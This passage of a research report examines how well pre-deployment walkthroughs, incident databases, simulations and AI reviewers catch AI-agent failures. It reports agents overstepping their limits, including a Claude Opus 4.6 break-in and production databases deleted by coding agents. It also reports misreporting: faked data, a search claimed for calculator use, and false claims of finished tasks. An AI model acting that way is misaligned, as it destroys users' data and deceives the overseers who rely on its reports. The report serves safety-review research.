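Some of the unsolved tasks may have been merely difficult, and discussing a task is not the same as breaking in somewhere. Still, the figure is a good reason for reviewers to ask what an agent will do when it cannot finish its work legitimately. The invoice agent, for example, might face an invoice due today from a supplier whose record has disappeared.

Even after an incident, experts may disagree about what an agent did or could have done. Two readers independently coded the 22 reports. They agreed in 86% of reports on whether several agents had worked together (kappa 0.74), in 77% on whether the agent had stopped safely (kappa 0.62), and in only 55% on whether the agent could have completed its task within its approved limits (kappa 0.33). In most of these disagreements, one reader inferred an answer and the other recorded it as unknown, so the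 reports were often unclear.

An incomplete report can also give the wrong idea of an agent's behaviour. In the January 2026 incident that Anthropic at first overlooked, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the abort command did not work. The agent then "attempted to give up seven more times". A report that mentioned only the break-in would have made the agent look more determined than it was. Reviewers could have found the faulty abort command beforehand by asking someone to try it.

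### What the incident records leave out

Wang and colleagues compared the records with "agent" in the title in their two databases. One database had 20 such records and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. The overlap was 6/30, or 20%, calculated in the same way as any-two agreement between reviewers. Among all 950 candidates, they found only 29 duplicates, or about 3%, although their search may have found an incident in one database and missed it in the other.

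A small overlap between two incident databases suggests that both are missing a lot. Suppose one lists 20 incidents, the other lists 16, and 6 appear in both. The second database then contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains about 30% of all incidents, there were about 53, and the two databases together list only 30 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both databases rely on published reports and tend to include the same well-publicised cases. Neither is likely to include a failure that a company noticed but didn't disclose.

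Records can also be wrong or out of date. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, although Railway recovered that data too. Both summaries are labeled as AI-generated, and they may predate the recoveries.

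Even a complete and accurate database would provide counts rather than rates. The 453 low-autonomy incidents do not show that chatbots are more dangerous than autonomous agents, because nobody knows how many times people used each. Three wrong payments would be alarming if the invoice agent had made 1,000 payments, but much less so if it had made a million.

Companies can calculate failure rates from their own logs. *Wink* (2026) describes an effort to measure how often coding agents at a large company misbehave in different ways during everyday work. Outsiders rarely have such logs. The public databases also do not record how much autonomy an agent had or whether anyone could have undone the damage, so reviewers can't easily use them to find deployments like the one they are reviewing.

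### Predictions checked against real use

Nobody appears to have checked a walkthrough's predictions about an agent against the agent's later record. OpenAI has tested forecasts of how its chat models would behave after release, but it based these on data, not expert judgement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details. They had the new model write the next reply, and an AI grader counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the results.

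The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, predictions from the simulation were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from the prompts.

The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one was far off. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to use its web browser as a calculator, but present this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not accurately reproduce the model's working environment, not because users' requests had changed.

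Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Walkthrough reviewers could therefore reasonably start from the record of a similar agent, although a company's first payment agent has no such record. Where a record exists, reviewers should have a specific reason for expecting a new agent to be much safer.

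Using one grader throughout also means that any kind of misbehaviour it fails to recognise will be missing from both the prediction and the check. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. Williams and colleagues had a language model play the part of the tools for OpenAI's internal coding agents. When the model had enough information about the original work, an AI judge mistook the simulation for the real thing 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This result shows that the simulation was realistic, but not that it can predict how often an agent will fail.

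*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same approach with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, which outsiders can also use. On average, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three. But the errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than in the rest. An outside reviewer using this method would therefore get the least reliable forecasts for failures like the invoice agent reporting a payment it never made.

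## Can more reviewers, stricter procedures or AI help find more?

More reviewers will usually find more failures, but only those that can be found by working through a scenario on paper. Better procedures and AI models can make the search more thorough, and models sometimes find failures that people miss. Estimating how many failures remain is much harder, because the usual estimates are too low when reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

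### How many reviewers are enough?

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted one formula to data from five user tests and six heuristic evaluations. If *p* is the average probability that one reviewer finds a given problem, *n* reviewers working separately should find this share of all the problems:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Each reviewer misses a problem with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* reviewers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The curve matched most of the data closely, with values of *p* from 0.12 to 0.58.

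Reviewers A and B found 30% and 25% of the invoice agent's 20 real failures, so their average *p* is 0.275. Five such reviewers should find about 80% of the failures, since 1 − 0.725<sup>5</sup> is about 0.80. The team might therefore add three reviewers and expect to miss only four failures.

But the formula uses one average for all failures. Suppose that 10 of the 20 are invisible on paper, perhaps because they depend on how the language model reacts to an unusual email, and that each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each of the others. The average is still 0.275, but five reviewers now find only about 49% of the failures:

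$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.45^5) \approx 0.49$$

| Number of reviewers | All failures equally easy to find | Half invisible on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 47% | 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 49% |
| 10 | 96% | just under 50% |

No number of reviewers can find more than half. The two cases look the same with one reviewer and similar with two, so a small team could easily assume the wrong one.

The assumption that reviewers cannot detect half of the problems is plausible. In the Builder study, reviewers working from the specification could reasonably have been expected to predict only 52 of the 103 problems that users later had.

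The formula also gave too low a total in Nielsen and Landauer's own data. Three groups reviewed the same telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. When Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to the results of the group with no usability training, it gave a total of only 12. Some problems were apparently so hard for these reviewers to find that the curve levelled off too early.

A team that estimates *p* from its own results will also usually get a value that is too high. Law and Hvannberg (2004), in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, analysed tests of an educational website by 17 people in four countries. The average user revealed 14% of the 88 problems. But the three people who used the English version revealed, on average, 40% of the problems their own group found. With *p* at 0.40, the formula predicts that three people will find 78%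 of all the problems, but these three found only 21 of the 88, or 24%.

They were users rather than reviewers, but a team that measures its reviewers against their own merged list will make the same mistake.

### Estimating the failures that everyone missed

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. Suppose an ecologist marks 60 fish from a lake, returns them, and later catches 50 fish, of which 30 have marks. Marked fish make up 60% of the second catch, so the 60 marked fish are probably about 60% of all the fish in the lake, which would make the total about 100.

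For the invoice agent, A found 6 real failures, B found 5, and they had 3 in common:

$$\frac{6 \times 5}{3} = 10$$

The true total is 20, but Nielsen and Landauer's method for two reviewers also gives about 10. The merged list has 8 real failures, so the team would think only 2 remained when there are 12.

The estimate is too low because A and B tend to find the same failures. A found 3 of B's 5, which suggests that A finds 60% of all failures, but A found only 30%. If both reviewers can see only the same ten failures, the team can't use their overlap to estimate how many others exist.

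False alarms push the estimate the other way. Before release, nobody knows which predicted problems are real, so the team would have to use the full lists of 10 and 8. With 3 shared, the estimate is about 27. It would fall to 20 if a judge matched one more pair of entries and rise to 40 if the judge matched one fewer.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof, describes another way the figure can come out too high. The researchers had earlier compared two lists of citations, one by label and one by name. Because an author needs only one kind of citation, the lists overlapped less than independent lists would. The same would happen if A reviewed only the agent's payments and B only its emails.

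Software engineers have used capture-recapture for inspections since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as a separate sample. *Transparent Combination of Expert and Measurement Data for Defect Prediction* (2014) refers to several successful studies, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that capture-recapture was more accurate than extrapolating from the pattern of defects found so far. Both papers say a useful estimate needs at least four inspectors, more than many walkthroughs have.

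Some versions of the method account for some bugs being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists two of them among the most effective in software engineering. Such versions can correct for a failure that only one reviewer in ten would notice, but not for one that no reviewer could notice.

A bad estimate can also look about as precise as a good one. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. In the main live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one log could not record, the interval contained the true number only about 19% of the time and was barely wider. The study counted actions rather than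 failures, but estimates of missed failures have the same problem when reviewers share a blind spot.

Of the uses Theodoro mentions, the closest to red-teaming is a security audit by a language model, in which each of several ways of looking at the system counts as a catch. The crowdtesting study is also close, since it estimates how many bugs a large group of testers has yet to report. A red team could try a similar estimate if it first grouped successful attacks by the weakness they exploited, so that fifty versions of one forged invoice didn't count as fifty discoveries.

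For a walkthrough, capture-recapture is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If four reviewers' lists barely overlap, the team should keep looking. If the lists overlap a lot, the reviewers may have found nearly everything, or they may all have missed the same problems.

### Do stricter procedures help?

Giving everyone the same scenario and the same definition of a failure is the most obvious way to reduce disagreement. In Sauro's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, four people reviewed two car-rental websites using the same two tasks. They reported 22 issues, of which 4 were found by all four and 8 were each found by only one person. Sauro calculates an average agreement of 57% and attributes this high figure to the shared method and tasks. But the calculation appears to count issues that both reviewers missed as agreement, so it is not comparable with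 any-two agreement. The studies in which everyone watched the same recordings are better evidence that fixed conditions help.

However, a shared scenario narrows what reviewers can find. As a compromise, all reviewers could complete a shared scenario and then write another of their own. The shared scenario would show how much they agree, and their own scenarios would widen the search, though nobody seems to have tested this combination.

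There is little evidence that adding scenarios about errors and recovery helps. The Builder's programmer included one and still missed 87% of the predictable problems.

A team can at least borrow ideas for such scenarios from agent testing. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed what an agent's tools returned in five ways: an error, incomplete data, far too much data, several plausible matches, or text with hidden instructions. Walkthrough reviewers could ask about each one. For example, they could ask whether the invoice agent will check with a clerk or choose for itself when a supplier search returns two companies with nearly the same name. Each reviewer could take one kind of trouble, since the requirements inspectors found more faults when they looked for one class at a time.

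The evidence for choosing reviewers carefully is stronger. On the banking system, the average person with no usability training found 22% of the problems, the average usability specialist 41%, and the average specialist who also knew telephone interfaces 60%. Nielsen and Landauer also cite a correlation of 0.57 between how many problems a person found in one evaluation and how many in another, so a company has some reason to invite back reviewers who did well last time.

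But experts miss some issues that beginners find. Two of Sauro's four reviewers each had over 30 years' experience, and the other two were new to the work. The beginners found 6 of the 22 issues that neither expert reported. Sauro thinks these were legitimate problems, but no users tested them, so some may be false alarms.

Few people yet understand both company payments and how language models fail, so a team reviewing the invoice agent may need an accountant and a security engineer.

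Reviewers should also write their own lists before discussing them. The formula assumes they work separately, but if they talk first, a confident first speaker could lead all five to look for the same problems. Separate lists also preserve doubts that a group might later forget, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found.

### How well do AI models review?

Two experiments from 2025 seem to contradict each other. The first, *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025), gave GPT-4 screenshots of two phone apps and had five experienced freelancers review each app. GPT-4 found 73% of the problems in one app and 77% in the other, while the five freelancers together found 57% and 63%. A single freelancer found about 18% on average.

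The second, *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), gave a related model 20 screenshots of a Brazilian website about mining. The model found 14 of the 66 issues that three experts had reported, or 21%. It also found 27 that the experts had not.

Much of the difference comes from the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues included GPT-4's own findings in the full list of problems, while Guerino and colleagues measured the model against the experts' list alone. If Guerino and colleagues had merged the lists, the model would have found 41 of 93 issues, or 44%, twice its score against the experts' list.

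Neither study had users test the problems, so researchers decided which ones were real. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, they rejected 95 of GPT-4's findings and 9 of the freelancers', so they judged about 66% of GPT-4's findings real, compared with 94% of the freelancers'. The researchers had encouraged false alarms by instructing GPT-4 to find at least two problems for each principle, whether or not two existed. It criticised the phone's own Wi-Fi icon, for example. GPT-4 found more problems overall than the freelancers, but it found 9 of the 14 most severe ones and they found 10.

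The freelancers found fewer problems as they moved from task to task, but GPT-4 did not, which was its one clear advantage. The Builder's programmer also left more blanks as he went on. A team without an AI reviewer could reduce this effect by giving each reviewer the scenarios in a different order, so that the same one does not always come last.

The two models also did worse on problems that unfolded over time. GPT-4 was weak at comparing screens, and Guerino and colleagues found their model better at criticising appearance than interaction. This weakness matters for agents because their worst failures often come from a sequence of steps that each look harmless alone.

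An AI model may miss failure points in a walkthrough because it is too good at the task. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, ten people using two phone apps revealed 10 potential failure points, while 16 runs by GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed only 3 in total. The models almost always completed the tasks, so they rarely expressed confusion. When the researchers asked them to rate how confusing each screen was, their ratings predicted where people had trouble. A team using an AI to review the invoice agent should therefore ask it how each step could fail, not just ask it to go through the steps.

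### Would several AI reviewers be better?

A company can run a model many times at little cost, but repeated runs are not independent reviewers. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI models with a security company's own code scanner. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 reported all of the flaws the scanner found in some categories, such as SQL injection, and none in others, such as insecure data transport. More runs will not help find a kind of flaw that the model never reports. However, the scanner defined the list of flaws, so the model may have left some out because it did not classify them as dangerous.

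Models can also stop too early. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 found 94% of the flaws in C programs with one flaw each, but only 46% in programs with nine. A short list from a model is therefore weak evidence that a system has few failures. Asking the model about one step or one kind of failure at a time may help.

Models from different companies should add some variety, but they also bring back the evaluator effect. For *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), people and models judged whether the same steps worked in AI-built web applications. The people agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of the steps. Two versions of Claude Sonnet agreed on 88%, but GPT-5.2 agreed with the other models on only 33% to 39%. The closely related models may agree because both are right or because they make the same mistakes. Severity is also hard to judge consistently. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt and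 Luchs (2025) had GPT-4o review 30 websites three times each. It was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less so about how serious it was.

Results for hazard analysis are also mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT wrote for an STPA, and another in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four models made sense. Neither figure measures how many hazards the models missed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy, but its models helped complete analyses that engineers had built.

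Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a stronger pair of models analysing the design of a hazard-analysis tool arrived at all 8 of the rules its developers thought should govern such a tool, while a weaker pair arrived at 3. But the developers scored this by searching the text for certain words, and they already had a list of the rules they wanted, which no one has for an agent that nobody has used yet.

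### Scenarios written by AI

A model can also write the scenarios for people to judge. This is attractive because a full analysis quickly becomes too large to manage. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes one that grew to dozens of stakeholders, hundreds of possible losses and thousands of hazards.

Some developers check generated scenarios more strictly than others. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, a model wrote 100 candidates for each type of risk, automated checks reduced them to 60, and experts inspected a sample. Naik and colleagues kept a scenario only if two people had independently approved it. They also threw out scenarios with several equally good solutions because these were hard to score. That makes sense for a benchmark, but walkthrough reviewers should keep such scenarios, since an agent at work will often have more than one reasonable option.

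People who approve scenarios one by one can tell whether each is realistic, but they are less likely to notice that a whole kind of scenario is missing. To measure such omissions, Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generated 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare and checked them against 125 legal requirements. In the best method, a model wrote scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules, and these covered only 48% of the requirements. Scenarios that started from imagined users covered 33%. The best method's advantage over simply asking the model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The coverage figures are approximate because a model also judged what each scenario covered.

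Generated scenarios can still expose problems that reviewers probably wouldn't think of. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that screened new customers against a sanctions list. In a simulation, the agent missed matches because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Reviewers of the invoice agent might likewise never ask how it handles a supplier called Müller. But Tuan and Sanyal found the fault by running the bank's agent, and a walkthrough of the same scenario might have missed it.

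### The competence shadow

An AI's list may also change what people look for. Siddique calls this the competence shadow and describes four ways it could happen. Reviewers may adopt the AI's idea of what counts as a failure. They may spend their time checking its findings rather than searching for other failures, and they may doubt a failure they found themselves because the AI did not mention it. Managers may cut the time for the review because the AI finished quickly.

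Siddique turns this into a calculation. Suppose a person working alone finds 85% of the failures, and an AI finds 65%. The four effects leave the person with 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of their ability, which multiply to about 10%. A person who starts from the AI's list then finds only about 9% of the failures that the AI missed, and the total is 68%:

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.10 \times 0.85 \approx 0.68$$

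| Arrangement | Share of failures found, in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 85% |
| AI writes a list, then one person reviews it | 68% |
| AI only helps with formatting and similar work | 84% |
| Three people and an AI work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| One person writes a list, then an AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique calculated these percentages from unmeasured inputs, chosen as plausible illustrations, and asks other researchers to measure them. The ranking also depends on uneven assumptions. The 90% leaves out time pressure, although Siddique believes it affects that arrangement too. If time pressure cut the person's ability by 15%, the figure Siddique suggests for people who work separately, the result would be about 81%, which is worse than using no AI. In the arrangement with three people, removing the AI would lower the result by less than 0.2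 percentage points.

The 85% for a person working alone is much higher than almost every figure for reviewers on paper. If the figure were reviewer A's 30% instead, starting from the AI's list would raise the total to about 66%, even with the full shadow. So AI assistance makes a review worse only if the people were already better than the AI.

The case for working separately is stronger. If reviewer A and the AI made their lists independently, and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 76% of the failures (1 − 0.70 × 0.35), compared with 66% if A started from the AI's list. The benefit would be smaller if they tended to miss the same failures, but A would still have searched without the AI's influence.

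Some evidence from outside safety reviews suggests that seeing an AI's list first could weaken reviewers' own analysis. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. Other research has found that people who work with automated systems tend to monitor the output at the expense of their own analysis. Researchers could test this effect on walkthroughs by giving half of the reviewers an AI's list at the start and the other half the same list after they had finished their own, then counting the real failures that each group added. Until someone runs that test, asking reviewers to write their lists first is a simple precaution, since they can still use the AI's list afterward.
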